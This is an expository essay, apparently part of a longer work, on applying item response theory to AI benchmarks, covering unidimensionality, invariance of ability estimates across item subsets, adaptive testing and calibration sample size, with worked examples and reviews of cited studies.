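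The other drawback appears when systems have answered different items that were not chosen at random. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated how badly plain averages rank systems in this situation.

In one simulation, eight security products faced six types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing. One weak product faced only the three easiest types, and the best product mostly faced hard ones. The rank correlation between average scores and true abilities was 0.81, compared with 1.00 in a simulation of language models with no missing results and a smaller range of difficulty.

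A larger set of simulations used ten systems and ten items, with 100 trials of each system on each item it attempted. Kang varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the range of difficulties from 0.5 to 5 logits. The correlation fell as low as 0.24 when missing results were related to difficulty, but never below 0.77 when they were missing at random. Random gaps still lowered the correlation because, with 70% missing, a system has results on only about three items, which may all be hard, and repeating them 100 times doesn't correct for that.

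The two-parameter model kept the correlation at 0.993 or above throughout. However, as the paper acknowledges, Kang generated all the answers from that model, so the simulations cannot show how well the model would do on real benchmarks that break its assumptions. The averages can fail under other models too, because their failure requires only that items differ in difficulty and that systems attempt different ones.

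Hardy and colleagues provide some evidence from real data with many gaps. They ranked models by their plain average over nine agent benchmarks and by estimates adjusted for tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds, then compared both rankings with results on four other benchmarks. The average rank agreement (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.46 for the plain averages and 0.79 for the adjusted estimates. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the adjusted estimates agreed better on all four benchmarks.

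A supporter of common tests would answer that testers should run the missing evaluations. When that is too expensive, they can compare each pair of systems on the items both have answered. This is fair to each pair, but the results may not form a ranking. For example, A may beat B on shared programming tasks, B may beat C on shared history tasks, and C may beat A on shared mathematics tasks. Robitzsch and Lüdtke's objection about Germany, Poland and Austria also applies, because each pair has taken a different test.

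## Do AI benchmarks measure a single trait?

An item response model with a single ability θ places every system on one line, whatever the results, so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. This is an advantage only if one trait accounts for what the answers to different items have in common.

### Two abilities on one scale

Suppose that performance depends on two abilities, coding and mathematics. Take a new pair of systems. A has a coding ability of 2 and a mathematical ability of 0, and B has the reverse. If every item in a test draws mostly on coding, the chance of success might depend on

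0.8 × coding + 0.2 × mathematics

which is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. On an item of difficulty 1, A succeeds 65% of the time and B 35%. On a test with the weights swapped, A has 0.4 and B has 1.6, so the order reverses.

Within each test, one number per system predicts the answers as well as two would, so a one-trait model fits and neither test alone would reveal a problem. People go wrong when they compare results across the tests. If A takes the coding test and B takes the mathematics test, both get 1.6 and seem equally able, although A is 1.2 logits ahead of B on one test and 1.2 behind on the other.

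Real benchmarks are more likely to contain separate coding and mathematics items, but the effect is similar. For example, a benchmark might have 80 coding items and 20 mathematics items, all with a difficulty of 0. A solves 88% of the coding items and half of the mathematics items, or 80% in total, which gives an ability estimate of 1.42 under the Rasch model. B solves 58% in total, which gives 0.31. These estimates are close to 1.6 and 0.4, so the number of items of each kind acts roughly as its weight, and each subset of items estimates its own mix of the two abilities.

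The weights that a test gives to coding and mathematics don't matter if the two abilities rise together. If every system is exactly as good at coding as at mathematics, a system with an ability of 1 in both gets 1 on any test, and a system with 2 in both gets 2. This can be true even if coding and mathematics are separate skills that come from separate training data. When a system's two abilities differ, the weights affect its score, but a system that is better than another at both still ranks higher under any positive weights. Unidimensionality therefore depends on both the items and the systems, and a set of items that is unidimensional for existing systems can stop being so when a new system has an unusual profile.

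Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If both abilities have normal distributions with the same spread, the chance that two randomly chosen systems swap places between two tests is

arccos(r) / π

where r is the correlation between the two weighted sums. For the coding-heavy and mathematics-heavy tests, 34% of pairs swap if the abilities are unrelated. The figure falls to 13% if coding and mathematics correlate at 0.8, and to 5% if they correlate at 0.965.

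### How to test for a single trait

One common test starts from the correlations between items, or between whole benchmarks. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across systems, then the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component has an *eigenvalue*, the amount of variance it accounts for when every benchmark's variance counts as 1. If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first eigenvalue is

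1 + (k − 1)r

For 12 benchmarks that correlate at 0.79, the first principal component accounts for 9.7 of the 12 units of variance, or 81%. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation between the benchmarks. *Factor analysis* is similar to principal component analysis, but it sets aside the variance specific to each benchmark and explains only what the benchmarks share. With a single factor, a benchmark's *loading* is its correlation with that factor.

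Even random data have some components that are larger than others. In *parallel analysis*, researchers generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables. This helps them avoid mistaking noise for a trait, but it can miss real traits when the first trait is strong. In the example with 12 benchmarks, the eigenvalues of the other eleven components add up to only 2.3, while the second component of random data typically has an eigenvalue above 1. A second trait would therefore have to account for more than 40% of the remaining variance for parallel analysis to detect it.

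Researchers also check whether benchmark scores remain correlated after accounting for the estimated trait. Local independence implies that these remaining correlations should be close to zero. If scores on two coding benchmarks are still correlated, the benchmarks share something that the trait does not capture.

Comparing predictions is more direct. Researchers hide some answers, fit one-trait and multi-trait models to the rest, and check which model best predicts the hidden answers. Extra traits always bring a model closer to the answers it was fitted to, but they improve its predictions of hidden answers only if they capture a real pattern.

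Every item has some peculiarities, so no real test would pass a strict enough check for a single trait. Psychometricians often settle for *essential unidimensionality*, which allows minor traits besides the dominant one as long as their effects average out over a long test. Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each, and systems differ in how well they understand each passage, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. Each passage moves a system's average by about 0.05 logits, and the 20 effects mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.22. A trait of the same size that affected half of all the items would move the average by 0.5 logits, and a longer test with the same proportions would not reduce this.

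### The case for one dominant factor

Scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found that the median correlations within and between categories differed by only 0.11. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 still means that two benchmarks rank about 23% of pairs of models in opposite orders, although some of these reversals would come from measurement error.

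Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the benchmarks that mattered most, so it is close to a plain average. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more regular than they are.

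In other analyses, the first factor accounts for a larger share of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, using data from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Based on parallel analysis, they retained one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor.

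The highest figure, 95%, comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which covers 23 cybersecurity tasks and ten models, but it may not be evidence of a single trait. The analysis standardised the columns of a table with 23 rows and ten columns, so the columns were probably the models. If so, the dominant component means that the models tended to score low on the same tasks. That would be true of almost any set of tasks with a wide range of difficulty, and it would be little evidence that the tasks rank the models alike.

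A larger collection of scores suggests two factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, most accurately when they used two factors. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variance among models on the benchmarks those models had in common. From a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, the method could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. That is accurate enough to tell roughly where a model stands, but perhaps not to rank leading models, which may well be less than 3.9 points apart.

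The number of factors also depends on the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an analysis of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51, so even this analysis found that the abilities overlap. The paper also reviews an analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance and a smaller factor covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

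### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch's own data contain a second component, though it was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It gives positive weights to agentic benchmarks, in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights to benchmarks of vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models. Developers can evidently give their models different strengths and weaknesses, so a comparison between a Claude model and an OpenAI model from that period depends somewhat on how many agentic tasks the test contains.

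A one-factor model can fit badly even when the general factor is strong. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed 3,792 models on the six benchmarks of an early Hugging Face leaderboard. All six loadings were high, between 0.65 and nearly 1, but the RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.304, and values of 0.08 or more count as poor. The RMSEA penalises misfit heavily when loadings are this high, and the model's predicted correlations differed from the actual ones by only about 0.05 on average. But the errors had a pattern. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have loadings of 0.92 and 0.74. If they shared only the general factor, their correlation would be 0.92 × 0.74, or 0.68. When Federiakin allowed an additional link between them, the predicted correlation rose to about 0.78,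 probably because MMLU also includes mathematics questions.

Removing a general factor from benchmark scores can itself create negative correlations between what remains. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer took this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the component weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, even if only noise remains. The positive correlations are more interesting because this effect pushes correlations down. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science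 questions, correlated at 0.59 with the competition problems of MATH, and GSM8K correlated at 0.53 with the programming problems of HumanEval, though with 19 models these figures are uncertain as well.

All these analyses treat a whole benchmark as one score, which hides any mixture of traits inside it. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, instead looked at single items, using the answers of 81 AI models to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to get a model to do something harmful. The prompts were direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, or requests to reproduce copyrighted text. After hiding a fifth of the answers, they compared statistical models with one trait against one with a separate trait for each kind of request. The best one-trait model gave the hidden answers an average probability (geometric mean) of 72%,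 and the three-trait model gave them 77%. The three-trait model predicted the hidden answers better in all five random splits of the data.

The traits for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, whereas the other items depend on whether it declines. At a correlation of 0.45, about 35% of pairs of models would rank in the opposite order on the two traits. When the researchers left out the copyright items, separate traits for the other two kinds of request raised the average probability only from about 75% to 76%, though they did so in every split again. Much of the problem therefore comes from the copyright items, which a tester could easily report separately. Most of the differences between developers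 on single items also disappeared when the researchers scored the three kinds of request separately.

A single trait fits safety benchmarks even less well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks and found that one factor fitted poorly, explaining 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The first two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with two benchmarks that reward refusal. At such correlations, OR-Bench-Hard and either of those benchmarks would rank about three quarters of all pairs of models in opposite orders. Refusing more can raise a model's score on those two benchmarks and lower it on OR-Bench-Hard,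 so an overall "safety ability" would depend almost entirely on the choice of benchmarks.

MMLU departs much less from measuring a single trait. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted item response models to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to its 14,042 questions. They gave each model one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for the remaining subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. The two-trait model predicted held-out answers better than a one-trait model, and the difference was statistically significant, but the sample was so large that even a tiny improvement could be. Log-likelihood rose by a total of 243.6 on the held-out 5% of answers (about 700,000), so the predicted probability of a typical answer rose by a factor of only about 1.0003.

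MMLU is a good example of essential unidimensionality. Paquin and Jain, however, conclude that a single score conflates separable abilities, because 22% of the 50 best models overall were not among the 50 best in STEM. But there are far fewer STEM questions than others, and ranking models on a random set of questions of the same size would leave out 14% of the overall top 50. Ranking them on random groups of whole subjects leaves out 22.4%, about as many as STEM does. The total is a fair summary of ability in both STEM and the other subjects for most models, but not for some models tuned for reasoning, which were considerably better at STEM than at the rest.

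Adding people to the comparison makes a single scale harder to defend. Most people find the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and do about as well as chance on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single trait can't explain both patterns. In a 2026 refit of Epoch's index, researchers therefore gave each test taker, human or AI, four traits, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-trait version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-trait version did. But the table of scores was only 6% full, and repeated runs disagreed about the traits until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The refit is good evidence that one trait is too few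 for people and AI models together, but much weaker evidence for these four traits in particular.

### Old and new systems in one sample

A general factor can also arise because a sample contains both old and new systems. Suppose that coding and mathematics are unrelated among systems released on the same day, with a standard deviation of 1 logit each, but that both improve by 1 logit a year. If s is the standard deviation that this trend adds, the correlation between the two abilities in the whole sample is

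s² / (s² + 1)

The correlation between the two skills is 0.80 for systems released evenly over seven years, where s is about 2, but 0.08 for systems released within a single year. The same skills can therefore look like one trait or two, depending on how widely the release dates are spread.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. Results on one of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, a range narrow enough that models can rank differently on different benchmarks.

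Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line of score against release date for each of the five benchmarks, then analysed what remained. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Krakauer also analysed separate periods and found that the share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 (only eight models) to 80% (seven models) and then 64% (four models). With four models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores would typically give a first component of around 60%, so the 64% figure is not evidence for or against the general factor.

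In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used more data and fixed the hypotheses in advance. The main analysis used 96 configurations, each a recent model with a particular reasoning setting, that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79% of the variance, close to the share expected if every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated. Parallel analysis retained one factor, and about half the variation in that factor was associated with release date. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first explained 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Removing the release-date trend lowered this to about 60%.

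Zhu then predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, using either one factor or three. For the four benchmarks of economically useful work, using three factors reduced the squared error by about 4% of a benchmark's variance. The improvement was clear with the best prediction methods, but one factor predicted better with methods based on decision trees. So parallel analysis found one factor in data where a few more helped with prediction, which fits its tendency to miss small traits when the first is strong.

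Model size can also make benchmark scores correlate, because large models tend to beat small ones at everything, even when they are released in the same month. Zhu reports that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also removed the part of each score that model size predicts, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor therefore remains after each of these adjustments, but it is weaker.

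The part that disappears reflects a real difference, because newer and larger models are better at most things. Almost any mix of items will therefore put a 2023 model and a 2026 model in the same order. The order of close rivals, however, can depend on the mix. In the two-ability example, call the average of a system's abilities its level, and half the difference between them (coding minus mathematics) its specialisation. The coding-heavy test then measures the level plus 0.6 times the specialisation, while the mathematics-heavy test measures the level minus 0.6 times the specialisation. Two systems swap places between the tests whenever their levels differ by less than 0.6 times the difference in their specialisation.

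Suppose coding and mathematics correlate at 0.8 across all systems, and each has a standard deviation of 1. If two systems' levels differ by 1, the tests almost always rank them in the same order. If the levels differ by 0.5, the tests rank them in opposite orders 6% of the time, and if they differ by 0.1, 71% of the time. A general factor can therefore account for most of the variance in a large sample and still not help decide which of two systems near the top is better.

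The same reasoning applies even to MMLU. Paquin and Jain put models' STEM ability and their ability in other subjects on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between a model's two abilities had a standard deviation of 0.19. Two models whose overall abilities differ by 0.13 would have roughly a one in three chance of ranking in a different order on the STEM questions than on the rest.

### A deep or a contingent general factor

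Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations of why a single component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. These abilities rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

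Benchmark scores look much the same whether the factor is deep or contingent, but the difference matters for invariance. If the factor is deep, a scale calibrated on today's systems has a good chance of holding for future systems and new kinds of task. If it is contingent, the scale holds only while developers keep improving everything at once. A developer that put all its effort into coding would produce a system like system A, whose ability estimate would depend on how much coding the test contained.

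Epoch regards the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic focused on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics without a similar investment there. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but that training could also generalise well to other tasks.

Epoch suggests that a better test would use an unusual benchmark that had not leaked into training data. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would support the deep view. But it is hard to tell what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret.

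Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such a test. They adapted three psychological tests for AI models: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep view would predict. But scores on the image version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Ten models are too few to choose between the two views, and scores on the image version may simply depend on how well a model processes images.

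## Do different item subsets give the same ability estimates in practice?

The most direct test of invariance is to estimate the same test takers' abilities twice, from different items, and compare the results. Researchers can also calibrate the same items twice, on different groups of test takers. Wright did both with the law students, and the estimates agreed well. Later studies of human tests gave more mixed results, and most studies of AI benchmarks have tested something slightly different.

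### Fan's comparison and the replies

In *Item Response Theory and Classical Test Theory* (1998), Xitao Fan compared the two frameworks on a large set of educational test data. Fan computed item statistics separately for different samples of test takers, including samples of high and low ability, and correlated the results. The classical difficulties, based on the proportion of correct answers, were about as stable as those from item response models. *An empirical comparison of Item Response Theory and Classical Test Theory* (Progar and Sočan, 2008) reports that empirical studies have often failed to find consistent differences between the two frameworks.

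However, Rupp's finding that correlations can miss differences between whole groups applies to classical difficulties too. Suppose that every item follows a normal-ogive curve of the same steepness, Φ(θ − b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group whose abilities are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the proportion who answer an item correctly is

p = Φ((μ − b) / √(σ² + 1))

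Analysts often convert p to −Φ⁻¹(p), which equals (b − μ) / √(σ² + 1). This is linear in b, so the converted difficulties from any two such groups correlate perfectly. For example, suppose three items have difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and ability has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the first group has mean ability 0, then 76%, 50% and 24% of its members answer the three items correctly. If the second has mean ability 1, the percentages are 92%, 76% and 50%. Every item looks easier in the second group, but the correlation between the two sets of converted difficulties is still exactly 1.

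Marosszeky, Shores and colleagues (2020) made a similar objection in *A Psychometric Replication of Fan (1998)*. They repeated and extended Fan's analysis on another large sample and found that classical item difficulties were not invariant across high- and low-ability groups, while Rasch difficulties were highly invariant. They concluded that analysts need to look at scatterplots as well as the size of the correlation to judge invariance.

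Simulations have not settled the question either. *Relationships Among Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory Frameworks* (2015) points out that earlier simulations generated their answers from item response models, which could favour those models. The paper used classical statistics that assume a normally distributed variable behind each answer, and found no advantage for either classical test theory or item response theory. But that assumption makes the classical statistics nearly an item response model.

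Sampling error also keeps correlations below 1, even when invariance is perfect. In *ROAR-CAT*, a test of word recognition, item difficulties from the calibration group correlated at 0.82 to 0.93 with those from three school samples. These correlations are hard to judge without knowing how much sampling error lowered them. The difference in difficulty between two items is easier to interpret. The invented word "hust" was harder than "ggnoi" by 3.55 to 3.81 in every sample.

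### Splitting a mathematics test

Kwan (2003), in *The application of measurement theory to tests in mathematics*, also compared estimates of ability from different items. The data came from 26,964 students who took a 35-item multiple-choice test used in a British project on school performance. Kwan split the items in three ways and estimated each student's ability from each part, with the Rasch model and with raw scores. After Kwan removed some extreme estimates, the correlations between the two parts were as follows:

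| Split | Rasch estimates | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Odd- and even-numbered items | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Number and algebra; shape, space and measures | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Easy and hard items | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The odd-even split is the baseline because it works much like a random split. Its halves contain similar mixtures of items, but their ability estimates correlate at only 0.62, since each half has just 17 or 18 items, too few to measure ability precisely. Splitting by content lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.57. Without the baseline, a reader might have taken 0.57 as evidence that algebra and geometry were quite separate abilities.

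The Rasch estimates and raw scores were about equally stable, but this comparison couldn't have shown much advantage for the Rasch model. All students answered the same items in each part, so the Rasch estimate was the raw score on a stretched scale. The model's advantage would appear when one student takes the easy items and another takes the hard ones. To test that, Kwan would have had to compare the levels of the estimates as well as correlate them.

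Time pressure may help explain the lower correlation between easy and hard items. Students had only 43 seconds per item, and more than 20% of them left each of the last eleven items blank. Those items were all in the hard part, so that part may have measured speed as well as mathematics. But removing them did little to close the gap, as the correlation between easy and hard items was then 0.42, against an odd-even baseline of 0.55. Guessing could also have lowered the correlation, and so could measurement error, because easy items measure strong students imprecisely and hard items measure weak students imprecisely.

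Before Kwan removed the extreme estimates, the correlation between Rasch ability estimates from the easy and hard items was only 0.01. The program had recorded an ability of −9 for 1,301 students on one part and 220 on the other. Many of these students were probably very strong, although Kwan took them to be very weak. The 1,301 cases seem to come from the easy part. Nearly everyone must have got its item of difficulty −3.29 right, so many zero scores are hardly possible and perfect scores are much more likely. A perfect score has an infinite maximum likelihood estimate, which the program may have recorded as −9.

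### Easy and hard subsets of AI benchmarks

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, ran two subset experiments on the HELM collection of 172 models. In one, they drew two separate random sets of 50 questions, estimated a model's ability from one set, and used that estimate to predict its answers on the other. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Predictions from the Rasch model had an average AUC of 0.78, while predictions from the tested model's average score had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

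This experiment does not test whether two subsets give the same ability, because the ability estimate has no effect on the AUC. For a single model, the Rasch formula ranks questions by difficulty alone. If we raised the estimated ability by five logits, every predicted probability would rise, but their order and the AUC would stay the same. An average score predicts the same probability for every question, so it can't rank them at all. The experiment does show that questions difficult for other models tend to be difficult for this one too, which invariance requires.

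The other experiment comes closer to testing this directly. For each dataset, Truong and colleagues left one model out of the calibration and drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. They estimated the model's ability from every subset and compared the results with an estimate from the whole dataset. The Rasch estimates were close to the whole-dataset value, while average scores, converted to logits, were often far from it. However, they counted a method as reliable if the range of its estimates included the whole-dataset value, a criterion that widely scattered estimates meet more easily than precise ones. They also tested only one model per dataset.

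They also tested new questions that two language models wrote to resemble those of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. They used 27 models for calibration and held out eight. The held-out models' ability estimates on the original and generated questions correlated at about 0.81. With eight models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.25 to 0.96.

### Rankings can agree when levels do not

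Suppose an easy and a hard subset rank all systems identically, but the easy subset gives

θ(easy) = 0.6 + 0.5 × θ(hard)

A system that gets 0.5 on the hard subset gets 0.85 on the easy one. Another system gets 0.8 on the hard subset and 1.0 on the easy one, so it is ahead on both. If the weaker system takes only the easy subset and the stronger one takes only the hard subset, the weaker system appears to be ahead, 0.85 to 0.8. The rank correlation between the subsets is 1, but comparing systems that took different subsets also requires each system to get the same result on either subset.

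*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* provides both kinds of evidence. It used responses from more than 3,000 LLMs to calibrate five benchmarks with the three-parameter model. To save computation, it divided each benchmark into sets of at least 100 items, calibrated each set separately and linked the sets through the LLMs, which had all answered every item. Ability estimates from random halves of the items had rank correlations between 0.977 and 0.996. The correlations for plain accuracy were between 0.943 and 0.994, so the rankings were already stable without the three-parameter model.

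The estimated ability levels were less reliable. Estimates from a fixed subset of 58 items from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, differed from whole-benchmark estimates by 1.57 on average, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3, and were mostly too low. Estimates from a random subset of 100 items differed by only 0.24. Even a carefully selected subset can do worse than a random one, so anyone who proposes a short version of a benchmark should compare it with a random subset of similar size.

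### Tests that adapt to each system

Adaptive tests depend heavily on invariance because each system gets its own selection of items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* describes a method called ATLAS, which repeatedly picks one of the five most informative items for a model's current estimated ability. It stops when the standard error falls to a chosen threshold, but always uses at least 30 items and at most 500. Two models typically share only 11% to 23% of their items.

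With a threshold of 0.1, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items, and its ability estimates differed from the whole-benchmark estimates by 0.157 on average. If errors are normally distributed, the average absolute error should be about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.08 here, but it was almost twice that. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the average error was 0.064, about what would be expected from the standard error. So the adaptive tests were accurate enough to separate most models, but the stated standard error was too small on HellaSwag. ATLAS's prior may contribute to this, as may minor traits that affect the selected items more than the others.

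New systems are harder to measure than those resembling the calibration sample. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the average error was 0.084 when ATLAS held out models at random, 0.091 when it held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, and 0.126 when it calibrated only on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. A test of accuracy therefore has to use systems left out of calibration, ideally ones newer than the calibration sample.

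Leaving only the tested system out of the calibration may not be enough if related systems remain in it. When an item is calibrated on responses from 30 similar systems, each system supplies about a thirtieth of the information about the item's difficulty. If the item is unusually hard for one of them, its estimated difficulty rises slightly, which hides about 3% of the discrepancy. If ten of the 30 are versions of the same base model and share its weaknesses, the calibration hides about a third.

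*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* therefore left out its six test models and their relatives, and calibrated on 102 other models. It then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved during training, on six benchmarks. To judge an estimate, it predicted the checkpoint's rank on a different benchmark of the same capability and measured how many places the prediction was off:

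| Method | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Using ability estimates instead of accuracy helped even when the items were chosen at random. With 500 items, most of the advantage disappeared, but scores from adaptive selection still fluctuated about half as much between checkpoints as accuracy on 500 random items. These results are good for tracking a model during training, but they concern ranks and fluctuations and don't show that different subsets give the same ability level.

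An adaptive test can't work properly for a system much better than all the systems used to calibrate it. If none of those systems solved a group of items, there is no evidence about which of those items are harder. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* recommends updating the calibration regularly for this reason.

### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 items

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested levels more directly. They assembled WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on 55 models and held out the other ten. From a held-out model's answers to 16 items, their method predicted its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points.

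That is impressive for so few answers. The method gives each model a general ability and several more specific ones, and it predicted better than a version with a single ability, so the result isn't evidence that one ability is enough. The method also uses a prior based on the models used for calibration, so a new system with an unusual combination of strengths would be harder to predict.

Using 128 items instead of 16 reduced the average error only to just under 6 points. If most of the error had come from having too few answers, eight times as many should have reduced it by almost two thirds. Part of the remaining error is noise in the results being predicted, since each task had only 128 held-out items. For a model with a 70% chance of answering each item correctly, that noise alone would produce an average error of about 3 points. The rest presumably comes partly from differences between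 tasks that the estimated abilities do not capture.

### Many items, few systems

A benchmark can have thousands of items, but a calibration learns about each one only from the systems that answered it. Suppose we know the systems' abilities exactly, and they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the standard errors would be roughly:

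| Systems in the calibration | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 55 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 102 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 172 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With 30 systems, a 95% interval for the discrimination would run from about 0.1 to 1.9, so we could hardly tell a nearly useless item from an excellent one. Real calibrations are less precise because they must also estimate the abilities. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* cites simulations by Jiang and colleagues (2026), who identified non-normal ability distributions and the imbalance between the numbers of systems and items as challenges for reliable evaluation.

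Asking the same systems again can reduce the noise in each system's result, but it does not solve this problem, because there are still thirty systems and their peculiarities still affect the item parameters. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* instead proposes using the probability a model assigns to the correct option, when it is available. In its simulations, adding systems with these probabilities improved the calibration more than adding the same number with only right-or-wrong answers. However, many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, and models that reason before answering may have no direct probability to use.

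Simpler models also help. Truong and colleagues found that the two- and three-parameter models predicted hidden answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because 172 AI models were too few to estimate the extra parameters well. The items may still have differed in discrimination, since a model that wrongly assumes equal discriminations can predict as well as a more accurate model with poorly estimated parameters. Truong and colleagues also trained a model to predict difficulty from the text of a question, and its predictions worked about as well as ordinary calibration on their data. This method uses data from old items to estimate the difficulty of new ones, though it could miss whatever makes a particular item unusual.

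Before relying on a calibration, testers can check whether the sample was large enough. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the tester simulates new answers from the fitted model, fits the model again to those answers and compares the new parameters with the old. The size of the errors matters as well as the correlation, and *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* defines stability by both. Because the simulated answers follow the model, this check can show that the sample had too few systems, but not that the items measure a second trait.

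Poor calibration affects subsets chosen by estimated difficulty more than random subsets. If each item's difficulty has an independent error of 0.40 logits, the errors mostly cancel in a random subset of 100 items, leaving an error of 0.04 in their average difficulty. They do not cancel if we use the same estimates to split the items into easy and hard halves, because some items look hard partly due to overestimated difficulty. If true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated gap between the halves will be 1.72 logits and the true gap 1.48. A new system would then appear about 0.24 logits more able on the hard half, even if the Rasch model were exactly true. With 172 calibrating systems, this false difference would be about 0.05 logits.

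### Running the check

A tester with a table of item-level answers can check invariance as follows:

1. Hold out the systems to be tested, together with their close relatives. Calibrate the items on the others.
2. Split the items at random, by difficulty and by content. Decide on the content groups before looking at the results, and keep items about the same passage together. To split by difficulty, rank the items using half the calibrating systems, and take the difficulties themselves from the other half.
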